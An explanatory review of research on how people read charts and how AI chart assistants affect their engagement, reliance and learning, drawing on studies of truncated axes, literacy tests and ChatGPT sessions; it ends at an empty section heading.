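# Overreliance on AI guidance when people interpret charts, and how to keep readers reasoning

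## What reading a chart involves and what an AI assistant can take over

Overreliance on AI guidance in chart reading means accepting an AI system's interpretation of a chart when it is wrong. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which reply to text with text and now usually accept images too. A person who cannot make sense of a graph in a news story or a company report can upload it, ask what it shows, and get a fluent paragraph back. Researchers disagree about how this affects the person's own reading of charts. To follow the disagreement, one needs to know what the person would have had to do without the AI, which a very simple chart can show.

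### The steps of reading a chart

An invented bar chart shows a country's unemployment rate as two bars, with last year's 4% on the left and this year's 5% on the right. The vertical axis starts at 3.5% rather than zero.

The reader first works out that each bar stands for a year and its height for the unemployment rate. Next, the reader follows the top of each bar across to the axis to read the values, 4% and 5%, and compares them. The rate rose by one percentage point, which is a quarter of its earlier value. Judging the trend is harder, because two bars show only the direction of change. Unemployment may have been climbing for a decade, or it may have bounced back from an unusual low. Finally, the reader has to decide what the chart cannot show, which here includes the cause of the rise and what will happen next year.

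Other accounts divide the process into fewer parts. Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, describe three steps in which people identify visual features such as the direction of a line, interpret the relations those features represent, and match the result to the labelled variables. Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments*, examine tests including one that sorts questions into reading the data (finding a value), reading between the data (comparing values) and reading beyond the data (extrapolating). Deciding what a chart cannot show does not fit easily into either scheme. It belongs as much to data literacy, the broader ability to question data and draw sound conclusions from it, as to visualisation literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts.

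The axis interferes with the comparison. A bar's height on the page is proportional to its value minus the value at which the axis starts, so the ratio of the two heights is

(5 − 3.5) / (4 − 3.5) = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.

The second bar is three times as tall as the first, though its value is only a quarter larger. It would be twice as tall if the axis started at 3%, and 11 times as tall if the axis started at 3.9%. Nothing in the chart is false, and the labels show where the axis starts. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a more exaggerated real example, aired by Fox News, in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first although the tax rate it shows is only 1.13 times as high.

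Experiments by Correll and colleagues suggest that an axis that doesn't start at zero can sway even careful readers who look at the numbers. In the first, 40 people rated on a five-point scale how different the values in a chart were, or how quickly they were changing. Ratings went up as the axis started further from zero, and the effect was not significantly smaller for line charts than for bar charts. Visibly marking the break in the axis did not reliably reduce it either. In the last experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated the size of the change about equally well whether or not the axis started at zero, but still rated it as more severe when it did not. The samples are small, but the effect appeared in all three experiments.

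Driessen and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, that misleading graphs mislead less than expected. They showed 247 US adults a line chart of the population of an invented bird in Denmark, with either a full or a truncated axis, and a story that described the bird as either endangered or a threat to the ecosystem. The story shifted people's judgement of the situation by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the axis had no significant effect once the analysis took graph literacy into account. Their conclusion seems too strong. Without graph literacy in the analysis, people who saw the truncated chart estimated the increase to be about nine percentage points higher than the others did, and this simpler comparison is fair because the charts were randomly assigned. The fuller analysis splits the effect of the axis into two terms and estimates each much less precisely. The finding about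 the story is better supported, and it matters here because an AI explanation is also a story presented beside a chart.

### Four levels of statement about a chart

A reader who has gone through these steps ends up with sentences, and the sentences differ in how anyone could verify them. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, asked 120 people to describe charts drawn from a set of 50, and sorted the resulting 2,147 sentences into four levels. Applied to the unemployment chart, the levels look like this:

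| Level | What it covers | Example | Can a reader check it against the chart alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elements | Chart type, title, axes, labels, colours | "The vertical axis starts at 3.5%." | Yes |
| 2. Facts | Extremes, differences, averages, correlations | "The rate rose from 4% to 5%." | Yes, as far as the axis allows a precise reading |
| 3. Perceived patterns | Trends, exceptions and overall shape, often in everyday words | "Unemployment jumped." | In part |
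| 4. Context | Causes, events, specialist knowledge | "Unemployment rose because car makers cut jobs." | No |

Lundgard and Satyanarayan call levels 1 and 2 perceiver-independent, meaning software could generate the content from the chart's specification and data without anyone looking at the picture. Levels 3 and 4 depend on a perceiver, and level 4 also depends on what that perceiver knows about the world.

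Readers are most easily misled at level 3 when the axis does not start at zero. A reader who doubts the word "jumped" and looks back at the chart will see a bar three times as tall as its neighbour and take that as confirmation. To test the sentence, the reader has to return to level 2, work out that the difference is one percentage point, and then decide whether that justifies the word. It might, because a one-point rise in unemployment puts a great many people out of work. Correll and colleagues reject a simple division of charts into honest and dishonest, arguing that no general standard determines how important a difference should look.

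Most of what people write about charts is at the upper levels. In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's corpus, 43% of the sentences were at level 3 and 13% at level 4, so readers could not fully check more than half of them by looking at the chart. In 2021 the two researchers thought only humans could write level 4 sentences. LLMs now write them readily, whether or not there are grounds for them.

### How well people read charts

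The most widely used test of visualisation literacy is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2016. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, and test-takers get 25 seconds per question. In one question, they use a line chart of oil prices during 2015 to estimate how much the price of a barrel fell from April to September. They have to find two points, read both values and subtract.

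*Mini-VLAT* (Pandey and Ottley, 2023) cuts the test down to 12 questions, one for each type of chart, and takes about five minutes. In one question, test-takers see bars of equal length, each divided into a country's shares of gold and other Olympic medals, and must pick the country with the lowest proportion of gold. Scores on the short and long versions correlated at 0.75, although only 30 people took part in that check.

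The VLAT and the mini-VLAT use only sound charts, whereas *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) tests people on misleading ones. It covers 11 kinds of "misleaders", which are choices in making a chart that can lead readers to conclusions the data do not support, such as an upside-down axis or a selective range of dates. One item uses the same trick as the unemployment chart. Two bars show the price of a water bottle in two stores, on an axis that runs from $34 to $40, and the test-taker has to give the price in store A as a proportion of the price in store B. The options are 17%, 25%, 50% and 90%. Since both prices lie between $34 and $40, only 90% can be right, but anyone who compares the heights of the bars will choose a much lower figure.

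American adults read well-designed charts with moderate accuracy. The 199 people Pandey and Ottley tested on the full, timed VLAT averaged 35 correct answers out of 53, or about 66%. Brockbank and colleagues dropped the time limit and found an average of 74.6% among 1,113 people. Most were university students, but the 399 members of the general public scored higher than the students on the VLAT and a second, shorter test combined (78.6% against 73.9%).

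People read misleading charts much less accurately than sound ones. Ge and colleagues gave 497 people 15 charts of each kind, and the average score was 80% on the sound charts and 39% on the misleading ones. The sample items in the paper offer three or four possible answers, so guessing alone would score roughly 25% to 33%. People who did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.63), but the gap in scores is too wide for ordinary reading ability to count as protection. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026) likewise treats the VLAT as a measure of comprehension and CALVI as a measure of critical thinking, and cites earlier work in which the mini-VLAT and CALVI were only somewhat correlated.

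These averages may overstate the public's ability, because they come from students and paid online participants, who are presumably at ease with screens and test questions. *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics* (Rice, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter method, a probability sample of 3,176 US adults, each of whom saw one chart of how older people live. When asked which of five conclusions the chart supported, 686 finished in under 25 seconds, too fast to have considered the conclusions properly. Only 141 rushed the simpler task of estimating four values. Rice and colleagues suspect frustration with the harder questions, though they concede that ticking boxes is also faster than typing numbers. In the bird study by Driessen and colleagues, three-quarters of participants got only one or two of four basic graph questions right, which may reflect the wording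 of the questions as well as participants' ability. All of this evidence is American. Designers can reasonably assume that most adults will find a value in a familiar kind of chart, but not that they will notice when the chart is flawed.

### What an AI assistant receives and returns

An AI chart assistant receives a picture of the chart, the data table behind it, or both, along with the reader's question. It returns text, and some systems can also change the chart or draw a new one.

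What the assistant can report depends on its input. Given only the picture, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) has to estimate the two unemployment rates from the bars and the axis, much as a person does. Given only the table, it has the exact values, 4 and 5, but a table has no vertical axis, so the assistant cannot detect that the reader is looking at one bar three times as tall as the other. To warn the reader about the exaggeration, it needs the picture or the specification from which the software drew the chart. Lundgard and Satyanarayan noted in 2021 that software can easily compute level 2 facts from the dataset but has much more difficulty recovering them from an image.

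Automatic descriptions of charts are older than LLMs. Lundgard and Satyanarayan's examples of products that computed summary statistics and put them into captions include Tableau's Summary Card and the Quill plug-in for Microsoft's Power BI, both of which worked inside business software and had access to the chart's data. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can be used much more widely, because they accept a screenshot of a chart from any source and answer open questions about it.

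In principle, such an assistant can take over every step of reading. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) surveys 48 papers and sorts the tasks in these systems into five groups: retrieving data, transforming it, choosing how to encode it visually, making sense of it, and navigating the view. Transforming data includes retrieving a value and computing a new one from it, which covers reading and comparing the two unemployment rates. Making sense of data covers the interpretation. The survey also lists reading visualisations, as opposed to producing them, among the gaps in the research so far.

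An AI assistant usually replies in continuous prose that mixes the levels of statement. Suppose it says that unemployment rose from 4% to 5%, a sharp deterioration that reflects weak manufacturing. The reader can verify the two numbers on the chart, but "sharp" is a judgement that the shape of the bars encourages, and the explanation about manufacturing comes from outside the chart. Even the numbers may not come from the chart. According to *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), vision-language models blend what they extract from the image with knowledge from their training, so a model could report an unemployment rate from its training text instead of the one the bar represents.

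### Engagement, reliance, comprehension and skill

Whether this kind of help is good for the reader depends on which of four things one means, and people often don't distinguish them.

Engagement is the reader's own work of inspecting the chart's marks, comparing values, and forming conclusions. Studies often approximate it by counting insights, which are statements about the data that the reader draws from the chart.

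Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, such as a report that unemployment tripled when it rose by a quarter. Underreliance is rejecting a right answer, as when the assistant correctly reports the rise of a quarter but the reader dismisses it because the second bar is three times as tall.

Comprehension with help is how well a reader can answer questions about a chart while the assistant is available. Retained skill is how well the same person reads a new chart later, without the assistant. A test such as the mini-VLAT measures retained skill only if people take it unaided.

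An invented example shows how accuracy, engagement, reliance and learning can diverge. A reader who answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly on her own gets an assistant that is right on 9, and she accepts everything it tells her. Her score rises to 9, but her engagement drops to almost nothing, and she overrelies on the one question where that is possible, the one the assistant gets wrong. We can't tell from the 9 how she will score without the assistant a month later. She may score 6 again, higher because the explanations taught her something, or lower because she has stopped practising.

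A more suspicious reader works through every question himself and overrules the assistant whenever they disagree. He is engaged and never overrelies, yet his score stays at 6 because he rejects the assistant's right answers along with its wrong one. Extra work with a chart does not guarantee a better reading either. In Correll and colleagues' study, the people who typed in the values still overrated the change. An assistant that withholds its answer and asks where the vertical axis starts will slow the reader down and may lead to a few more wrong answers today, but in exchange the reader will check the axis of the next chart without being asked.

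## Recognising when AI guidance has reduced engagement with a chart

Readers who have stopped working with a chart can still answer questions about it correctly if the assistant supplies the answers, so scores may hide a loss of engagement. Behaviour is a better indicator, since these readers may inspect fewer parts of the chart or draw fewer conclusions from it. But effective help can also reduce activity. Someone who asks what a colour stands for, instead of hunting for the legend, saves effort without losing anything. This efficiency is hard to tell from disengagement, and few experiments so far can separate the two cleanly.

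### Fewer insights from an assistant that helped

Choe, Lee and colleagues (2024) raised the concern in *Enhancing Data Literacy On-demand*. They built an LLM application to help people with low data literacy when they come across a complex chart. Earlier research had concentrated on text, but Choe and colleagues noticed that visual cues also matter when people interpret charts. Users can type a question or annotate the chart. The application sends the current annotations to the LLM, which can propose its own and suggest follow-up questions. On the unemployment chart, for instance, a user could mark the gap between the two bars and ask whether it is large, and the assistant could reply by marking where the axis starts.

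In a study with 26 participants, the application helped people interpret charts and supported learning by answering their specific questions and encouraging them to explore further. Annotation let them show what interested them without describing it, which probably helps novices who don't know what the parts of a chart are called. However, the LLM's help also led people to engage less with the system and draw fewer insights from the charts. Choe and colleagues infer that people "may have over-relied" on the assistant, especially those with little data literacy or motivation.

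The word "may" is right here, because a count of insights cannot show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. A user could record only two insights, get both from the assistant, and be correct on both. Twenty-six people are also too few to settle whether low literacy was the reason. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares LLM chat with graphical displays in industrial tasks, did not find the difference it predicted between people with high and low data literacy.

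Still, efficiency explains a drop in insights less easily than it would a drop in clicks. An efficient reader gets the same insights from less work, or more insights from the same work, but these readers got fewer. The most charitable explanation is that they already had what they wanted. Someone who only wants to know whether unemployment rose needs just one insight. That explanation would fit a newspaper reader with a single question better than an analyst, whose job includes finding things nobody has asked about.

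The same assistant encouraged exploration and reduced engagement, possibly at different moments. An explanation gets the reader past the first obstacle, such as an unfamiliar type of chart. If it also leaves the reader feeling that there is nothing more to find in the chart, they stop exploring.

### The performance illusion

The research group's summary of the project, also titled *Enhancing Data Literacy On-demand* (2024), warns that LLM guidance may reduce engagement and create "performance illusions". Readers under such an illusion feel they understand more than they do.

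Education researchers have long used a similar idea, the illusion of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), which concerns explainer videos, describes it as a gap between what learners believe they understand after an explanation and what they actually understand. Even good explanations can create this illusion. Learners who believe they understand something may not engage with it more deeply because they see little reason to keep studying it.

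Suppose a reader reads an AI explanation of a chart and expects to answer 9 out of 10 questions about it correctly without help, but gets only 6 right. Her illusion of understanding is the three-question gap between her expected and actual scores. A second reader also gets 6 right but expected 6. He understands the chart no better than she does, but he knows that he has gaps and is more likely to look at the chart again. The assistant's accuracy does not affect this measure, so even a faultless explanation can produce an illusion.

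LLMs may be especially good at producing overconfidence because they write fluently. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a detailed, confident explanation can make people rate their own understanding more highly and trust the AI more, because it is hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely reading a fluent one. The paper does not treat overconfidence as inevitable. People working with AI sometimes underrate themselves, and explanations that show where their reasoning differs from the model's can make their self-assessment more accurate.

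*More Than Chatting* (2024) provides the closest evidence from visualisation teaching, though it is only suggestive. In a three-week workshop, 30 graduate students used LLMs such as ChatGPT and Claude for data visualisation. Their engagement and confidence rose significantly, but their proficiency improved only modestly. Some of the extra confidence was justified, but a teacher who went by confidence alone would have overrated the workshop. Anyone who judges a chart assistant by asking its users how well they understood could make the same mistake.

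### ChatGPT compared with a search engine

An AI assistant often replaces another kind of help rather than unaided reading. Choe and colleagues say in their project summary that the public's main resource for understanding complex charts is often just Google. *A Pilot Study Comparing ChatGPT and Google Search* (He, Welsch and Jacucci, 2024) compared the two using a map and a line chart of countries' carbon dioxide emissions per person from 1960 to 2021.

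They randomly assigned 25 students to explore these charts with either a ChatGPT panel or a Google search panel. ChatGPT had the data, a description of the charts and the participant's task. Whenever a participant selected a year or a country, the system also sent ChatGPT a message about the click and an image of the resulting view, and ChatGPT responded. The search panel had no information about the charts. In one task, participants wrote as many notes as they could, each linking a discovery in the data to outside evidence such as a policy or a news event. In the other, they wrote a single note that proposed a hypothesis or generalisation and explained their reasoning.

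The researchers counted clicks on the charts and hovers longer than three seconds. People with the search panel explored the charts more than people with ChatGPT. The difference was clear in the single-note task (p = 0.01) but smaller and not significant in the many-notes task (p = 0.22). Fewer actions did not lead to visibly worse work. The two groups' notes received similar grades, and the number of notes in the many-notes task did not differ significantly (a median of 3.5 for the ChatGPT group and 4.5 for the search group).

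The ChatGPT group got the same results with less activity, which could reflect efficiency, disengagement or annoyance. The design of the chat panel makes it hard to tell which. After each click on a year or country, participants had to wait for ChatGPT to finish its answer before they could click again, and five of them complained about it. He and colleagues presume that people would have interacted more with the charts without the wait. If ChatGPT had made participants more efficient, one would also expect them to finish sooner. They didn't, though they may have spent some of their time waiting.

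Participants' questions and writing are more informative. ChatGPT users asked a wider range of questions, including how much China's emissions rose between 2002 and 2011. For emissions per person, they could have found the answer on the line chart by hovering over each year and subtracting. An assistant takes over this sort of step most easily. Whether losing it matters depends on whether the person wanted the number or needed practice at finding it.

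Almost everyone in both groups pasted text from their source into their notes, so copying is not unique to AI users. But one ChatGPT user copied large amounts of text without reading the chat, and another entered a wrong answer about which year had the biggest fall in emissions. The second case fits the definition of overreliance, and the data needed to correct the error were on the screen. By contrast, three of the 12 search users never found the answer they were looking for. People who find nothing useful in a search know the question is still open, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot can lead them to stop looking.

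Reduced engagement did not show in participants' own ratings. Both groups rated their confidence in their notes at a median of 4 out of 5. The ChatGPT group reported learning slightly more (a median of 5 against 4.5, not a significant difference), but the researchers did not test learning. They contrast this with earlier research on programming exercises, in which students using ChatGPT succeeded more often and in less time but did worse on questions about the topic. The researchers analysed the behaviour of only 23 people, after removing two ChatGPT users who had turned to search engines on their own, so the pilot can't show whether the same happens with charts.

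### What the chat format contributes

A chat assistant differs from a written explanation in format as well as in using an LLM, and the format alone could affect engagement. To test this, Chen, Shete and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same across formats in *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques*. They taught 25 designers and design students about heatmaps, which show values as shades of colour, and treemaps, which divide a rectangle into smaller ones whose areas represent values.

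Every participant used a plain document for one kind of chart. For the other, about half used a "scrollytelling" page, on which the chart changes as the reader scrolls through the text, and the rest used a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script and could not answer open-ended questions. Users chose topics from a menu and could skip what they already knew or return to earlier sections. The experiment therefore provides evidence about conversation as a way of presenting material, but no direct evidence about LLMs.

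On average, participants rated the chatbot 4.42 out of 5 for engagement, the scrolling page 4.23 and the plain document 3.00. On a five-question quiz about reading the charts, they averaged 4.76 after the interactive formats and 4.48 after the document, but the difference was not significant. Nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the quiz was too easy to reveal much. But when participants had to build a chart from a table of data and a set of shapes, they followed an average of 6.20 out of eight design guidelines after an interactive tutorial and 5.32 after the document (p = 0.04). Low-scoring charts typically lacked legends and value labels.

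Conversation, then, does not have to make people passive. One participant said the chatbot kept her attention because she had to decide what to click next. The option to skip sections also provides the clearest example in these studies of lower activity that reflects efficiency, since a designer who already knows how to label a treemap gains nothing from reading about it again. But an LLM assistant can answer at once, without the reader having to make any such decision. *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension* (2024) examines how much an assistant should require of the reader by comparing passive and proactive assistants.

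The engagement ratings also record only how absorbing a tutorial felt, which does not show how much readers engaged with the chart. A reader can be absorbed in a conversation with an assistant and hardly glance at the chart beside it.

### Experiments that point the other way

AI help does not always reduce the number of insights people find. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) tested a system that helps people move from a summary to more detail, for example from a national unemployment rate to the rate in each region. The system uses an LLM to recommend how to break down the data and to generate insights along the way. People identified an average of 6.6 insights with the system and 3.9 with the baseline, and in interviews they gave the impression of examining the data carefully and thinking about what to look at next.

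The kind of help on offer can't fully explain the contrast with Choe and colleagues. Recommendations about where to look may send people back to the data more than answers do, but the assistant in the earlier study also suggested follow-up questions. Another possible explanation is that the higher count includes insights people took from the system. If the LLM offers an insight and the user agrees with it, a simple count doesn't distinguish it from one the user worked out alone.

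*Living Dashboards* (2026) tested a dashboard, or page of linked charts, that rearranges itself as people use it and includes an AI assistant. Participants answered more tasks correctly with it than with the baseline and reported a lower workload. The study was small, and the two versions differed in both the rearranging and the AI, so the improvement may not be due to the assistant. At first, participants asked the assistant what an axis displayed or which unit a column used. Later, some worked out an answer themselves and then asked the assistant to confirm it. One participant drilled down correctly before asking whether the approach was right.

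A log of that session would show frequent use of the AI, even though the participant had done the reasoning. A question asked after the reader's own attempt is usually a check, whereas one asked before any attempt may hand over the whole task. Even then, handing over can be sensible. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants valued a chatbot most for retrieving data, filtering it and calculating. When speed was important, fifteen said they would choose the chatbot, three the dashboard and two both. When the task needed analysis, eight chose the chatbot, seven the dashboard and five both. People seem to have some sense of which work they can safely delegate, although they may not make the same choice when busy at work as they do on a questionnaire.

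Many evaluations would miss disengagement if it occurred. *VizTA* (2025) tested a conversational assistant for charts of statistical distributions. It measured how efficiently people understood the charts with AI help but, as the paper acknowledges, did not adequately measure their reliance on that help or their long-term learning. Its participants were mostly graduate students who already handled data well. Brossier and colleagues also point to evaluation gaps in their survey of LLM systems for visualisation.

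### What eye tracking can and cannot show

Clicks are a poor record of reading, since a person can study a chart for a minute without touching the mouse. Eye tracking, which records where people look and for how long, could show whether they return to the chart after reading the AI's text. There is little published evidence on this. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants, covering material such as subtitles, essay feedback, faces, advertisements and chest X-rays. None of the studies examined people reading a data chart beside an AI explanation.

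Some of the tasks studied are similar enough to chart reading to be useful. In a study by Yao and colleagues, people corrected machine translations with or without suggestions from GPT-4. With the suggestions, they spent less time looking at the source text, especially when told to edit lightly. The source text is comparable to a chart because it is the only thing in view that people can check the output against. Xu and colleagues found that students with an AI search tool gave less sustained attention to a lecture video but switched more often between the search tool and a simulation. More favourably, Morita and colleagues found that AI summaries supported broader coverage of the main document. Resulbegoviq and colleagues conclude that AI content often redistributes attention but does not uniformly increase or reduce it.

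They also warn against reading thoughts from gaze. A long look may mean interest, effort or confusion, and repeated looks may come from careful comparison or from failure to understand. An experienced reader might need only a glance at a chart's axis to notice that it starts at 3.5%, while a novice might stare at the same spot without seeing the problem. Never looking at the axis is easier to interpret, because a reader with no prior knowledge of the chart can't have checked the axis without looking at it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* also examines whether people go back to the original evidence when an AI's output deserves scrutiny, but with chest X-rays instead of charts.

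### Signs that a reader has stopped working with the chart

Most designers and teachers have no eye tracker, but they can watch a reader work, look through session records, read what the reader writes and ask a few questions afterwards.

A fall in chart interactions, such as hovering, filtering and selecting, is the easiest sign to record, but it is also the easiest to misread. It means little without a comparison, ideally with how the same person uses a similar chart without the assistant. The interface must also let the reader use the chart while the AI is answering. A static image may have nothing to click, so an observer has to look for other signs, such as the reader pointing at a bar or quoting a value the assistant has not mentioned. The reader's actions straight after an AI answer are more informative than the total number of interactions. A reader who goes back to the chart may be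 checking the answer. Some participants in the industrial study instead asked the assistant the same question again when they suspected an error, which checked the answer only against the AI.

Asking the assistant few questions is just as ambiguous a sign, because the reader may be working independently or may not know what to ask. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about complex chart types, points out that novices may struggle to identify gaps in their knowledge and so to think of suitable questions.

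Readers can produce fewer insights, or the same number of narrower ones. Four notes on the emissions charts might compare different countries and periods, or they might all restate China's rise. It helps to record which part of the data each insight concerns and which of the four levels of statement it belongs to. A set that contains only single values, or only causes from outside the chart, suggests that the reader has skipped the patterns in between.

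Counting the assistant's insights as the analyst's own can make her look more efficient when she is reasoning less. Suppose an analyst normally makes 20 chart interactions and records five insights, or 0.25 per interaction. With an assistant, she makes six interactions and records four insights, or about 0.67 per interaction. If three of those four came from the assistant, she contributed only one insight in six interactions, or about 0.17 per interaction, and did less reasoning than before. That should concern her teacher, though her employer may not mind if all four insights are correct.

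When a reader states a conclusion in the AI's own words, it may have come from the AI rather than the chart. Overlap between the reader's notes and the assistant's messages is simple to measure, but some matches are uninformative. Any correct account of the unemployment chart will say that the rate rose from 4% to 5%, so a match there proves nothing. A match on "a sharp deterioration that reflects weak manufacturing" is stronger evidence, because two readers are unlikely to choose that phrase independently and the chart doesn't show manufacturing. However, people also borrow good wording for conclusions they have checked, and they can paraphrase one they haven't. Asking the reader to point to the part of the chart that supports the sentence separates these cases better than text-comparison software does. When nobody can ask, researchers can classify what people do in the conversation, as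 *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) did with 60 ChatGPT sessions by 20 novices.

High confidence with weak recall is a sign of the performance illusion. One can check for it by hiding the chart and the conversation, then asking the reader how sure they are of their interpretation and what the chart showed. The questions should cover the main pattern and its limits rather than exact values, because charts exist partly to spare people from memorising numbers. A reader who remembers that the axis made a small rise look large has understood the chart, even if they forget whether the rate was 4% or 4.2%. If a reader is certain that unemployment soared but can't say over what period or compared with what, they probably remember little beyond the assistant's conclusion.

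## Why readers accept an AI interpretation without checking it

Readers accept an AI's interpretation unchecked for at least four reasons. Accepting an answer takes less effort than reading the chart. Fluent text and tidy charts look trustworthy. Readers turn to the AI because they lack the skill they would need to check it. And nothing prompts them to check unless something looks wrong. Few experiments with charts isolate any of these causes. The closest look at all four together is *Vibe Visualizing*, in which Lee and colleagues recorded what novices did when ChatGPT drew and explained charts for them.

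### Sixty sessions with ChatGPT

The 20 participants were aged 18 to 30, and 14 were students. None had training or professional experience in data science, visualisation or graphic design. None had made charts with tools such as Excel or Tableau, but 16 had used conversational AI. Each participant received a dataset about either films or cars and worked through three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. For each task, they started a new chat, talked to ChatGPT for as long as they liked, and then wrote down three to five insights, which could be their own or ChatGPT's. They also rated the results and gave an interview.

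Three of the researchers analysed the 60 conversations in batches of 20. They labelled each batch independently, then met to settle their disagreements, and ended up with 64 codes for what ChatGPT and the participants did. They then reviewed the earlier sessions using the finished list. They did not measure how often they had disagreed before settling on labels, so the judgements about chart quality rest on the shared view of three people who know visualisation design well.

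The coders judged 22 of the 178 charts unusable and another 20 "less usable", meaning that they supported little or only trivial interpretation. The average chart had 1.89 design flaws, most often missing units, labels that didn't suit the data (such as money in scientific notation) or a truncated axis. Of the 60 sessions, 26 had an unusable or less usable chart, a factually wrong insight in the participant's notes, or both. Gemini and Claude drew charts with fewer flaws from the same opening prompts, so these rates may not hold for other assistants.

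Participants were still fairly content, rating their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.73. Twelve of the 20 copied at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions, though only three adopted one that the coders considered inappropriate. In all 60 sessions, the coders found only three attempts to verify data, mostly requests for the equations or methods ChatGPT had used. There may have been more, because the count excludes anyone who silently compared ChatGPT's sentences with the chart.

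None of the 11 wrong insights in participants' notes was copied from ChatGPT, although these figures suggest that participants accepted its mistakes. Participants reached all 11 on their own, ten of them from charts that were unusable, hard to use, cluttered or badly designed. At three to five insights per session, participants would have recorded between 180 and 300 in all, so only about 4% to 6% were wrong. The coders did find problems with ChatGPT's interpretation of 33 charts, but that category includes claims that the data support even though the chart doesn't show them.

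These participants were misled mainly by the picture, which ChatGPT had also drawn, so checking its sentences against the picture would have helped little. Someone who uploads a newspaper graph can check the assistant's account against it, because the assistant didn't make the graph. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how rarely novices check than of how often they accept a false explanation of someone else's chart.

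### Taking an answer costs less effort than reading

Interpreting even the two-bar unemployment chart takes several steps, while the assistant's interpretation is one sentence long. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They contrast this with using a calculator, where people hand over one operation but keep control of the reasoning.

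Three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used an adapted test of reasoning puzzles. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than with unaided reasoning when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time, so they distinguished good advice from bad only slightly.

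The 15-point loss is the most informative of these results because people working alone would have solved some of the puzzles that the chatbot's users got wrong. Lack of ability therefore does not fully explain the users' errors. They either saved themselves the effort or deferred to a confident answer. Chart readers face a similar choice when an axis is truncated, because the first impression is wrong and a little arithmetic corrects it. However, the puzzles contained no charts, and seeing a bar might prompt people to check the evidence when a verbal puzzle would not.

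### When the skipped work was also practice

Readers who skip work that would have given them practice may be less able to check the next answer. The evidence on this comes from mathematics and essay writing, and it conflicts.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known result, from a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice did 48% better on the practice than students without it, but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

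Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to interpret and manipulate a plot. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In a separate placement test, response times showed a similar but smaller divergence when students worked unsupervised, and none when they were supervised. Supervised students also became less likely to solve the word problems. Their odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in odds would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 43%. The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the study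 times and test results come from different groups of students. AI use is the most plausible explanation for these results, but nobody has followed individual students to confirm it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in a randomly chosen half of the computer labs. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students from those labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, though that result is uncertain (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain part of the initial lead, which fell by almost half when Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted breaking the test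 rules. They found no violations in the session a week later.

How students used the AI may explain some of the conflict. Among those who used it, 61% used it only as an aid, mainly to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work. Those 9% handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison involves only a handful of people, who chose how to use the AI. The fixed session length probably matters too. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, whereas someone who saves effort on a chart at home can stop early.

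Applying these findings to chart reading is an inference, because none of the studies tested whether people who had used AI could later read a new chart alone. In the ALEKS data, the time students spent on graphs stayed stable. This could mean that graphs keep people working, but more likely it reflects the difficulty of copying an interactive plot into a text box. That difficulty matters less now that assistants accept screenshots and can operate a browser, and Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of problem a moving target. Chart readers also have different goals from students, since most have no exam ahead of them and many need a fact only once. The difference between asking how a truncated axis works and asking what a particular chart shows seems likely to carry over, because only the answer to the first question is much use on the next chart.

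### Fluent text and tidy charts look trustworthy

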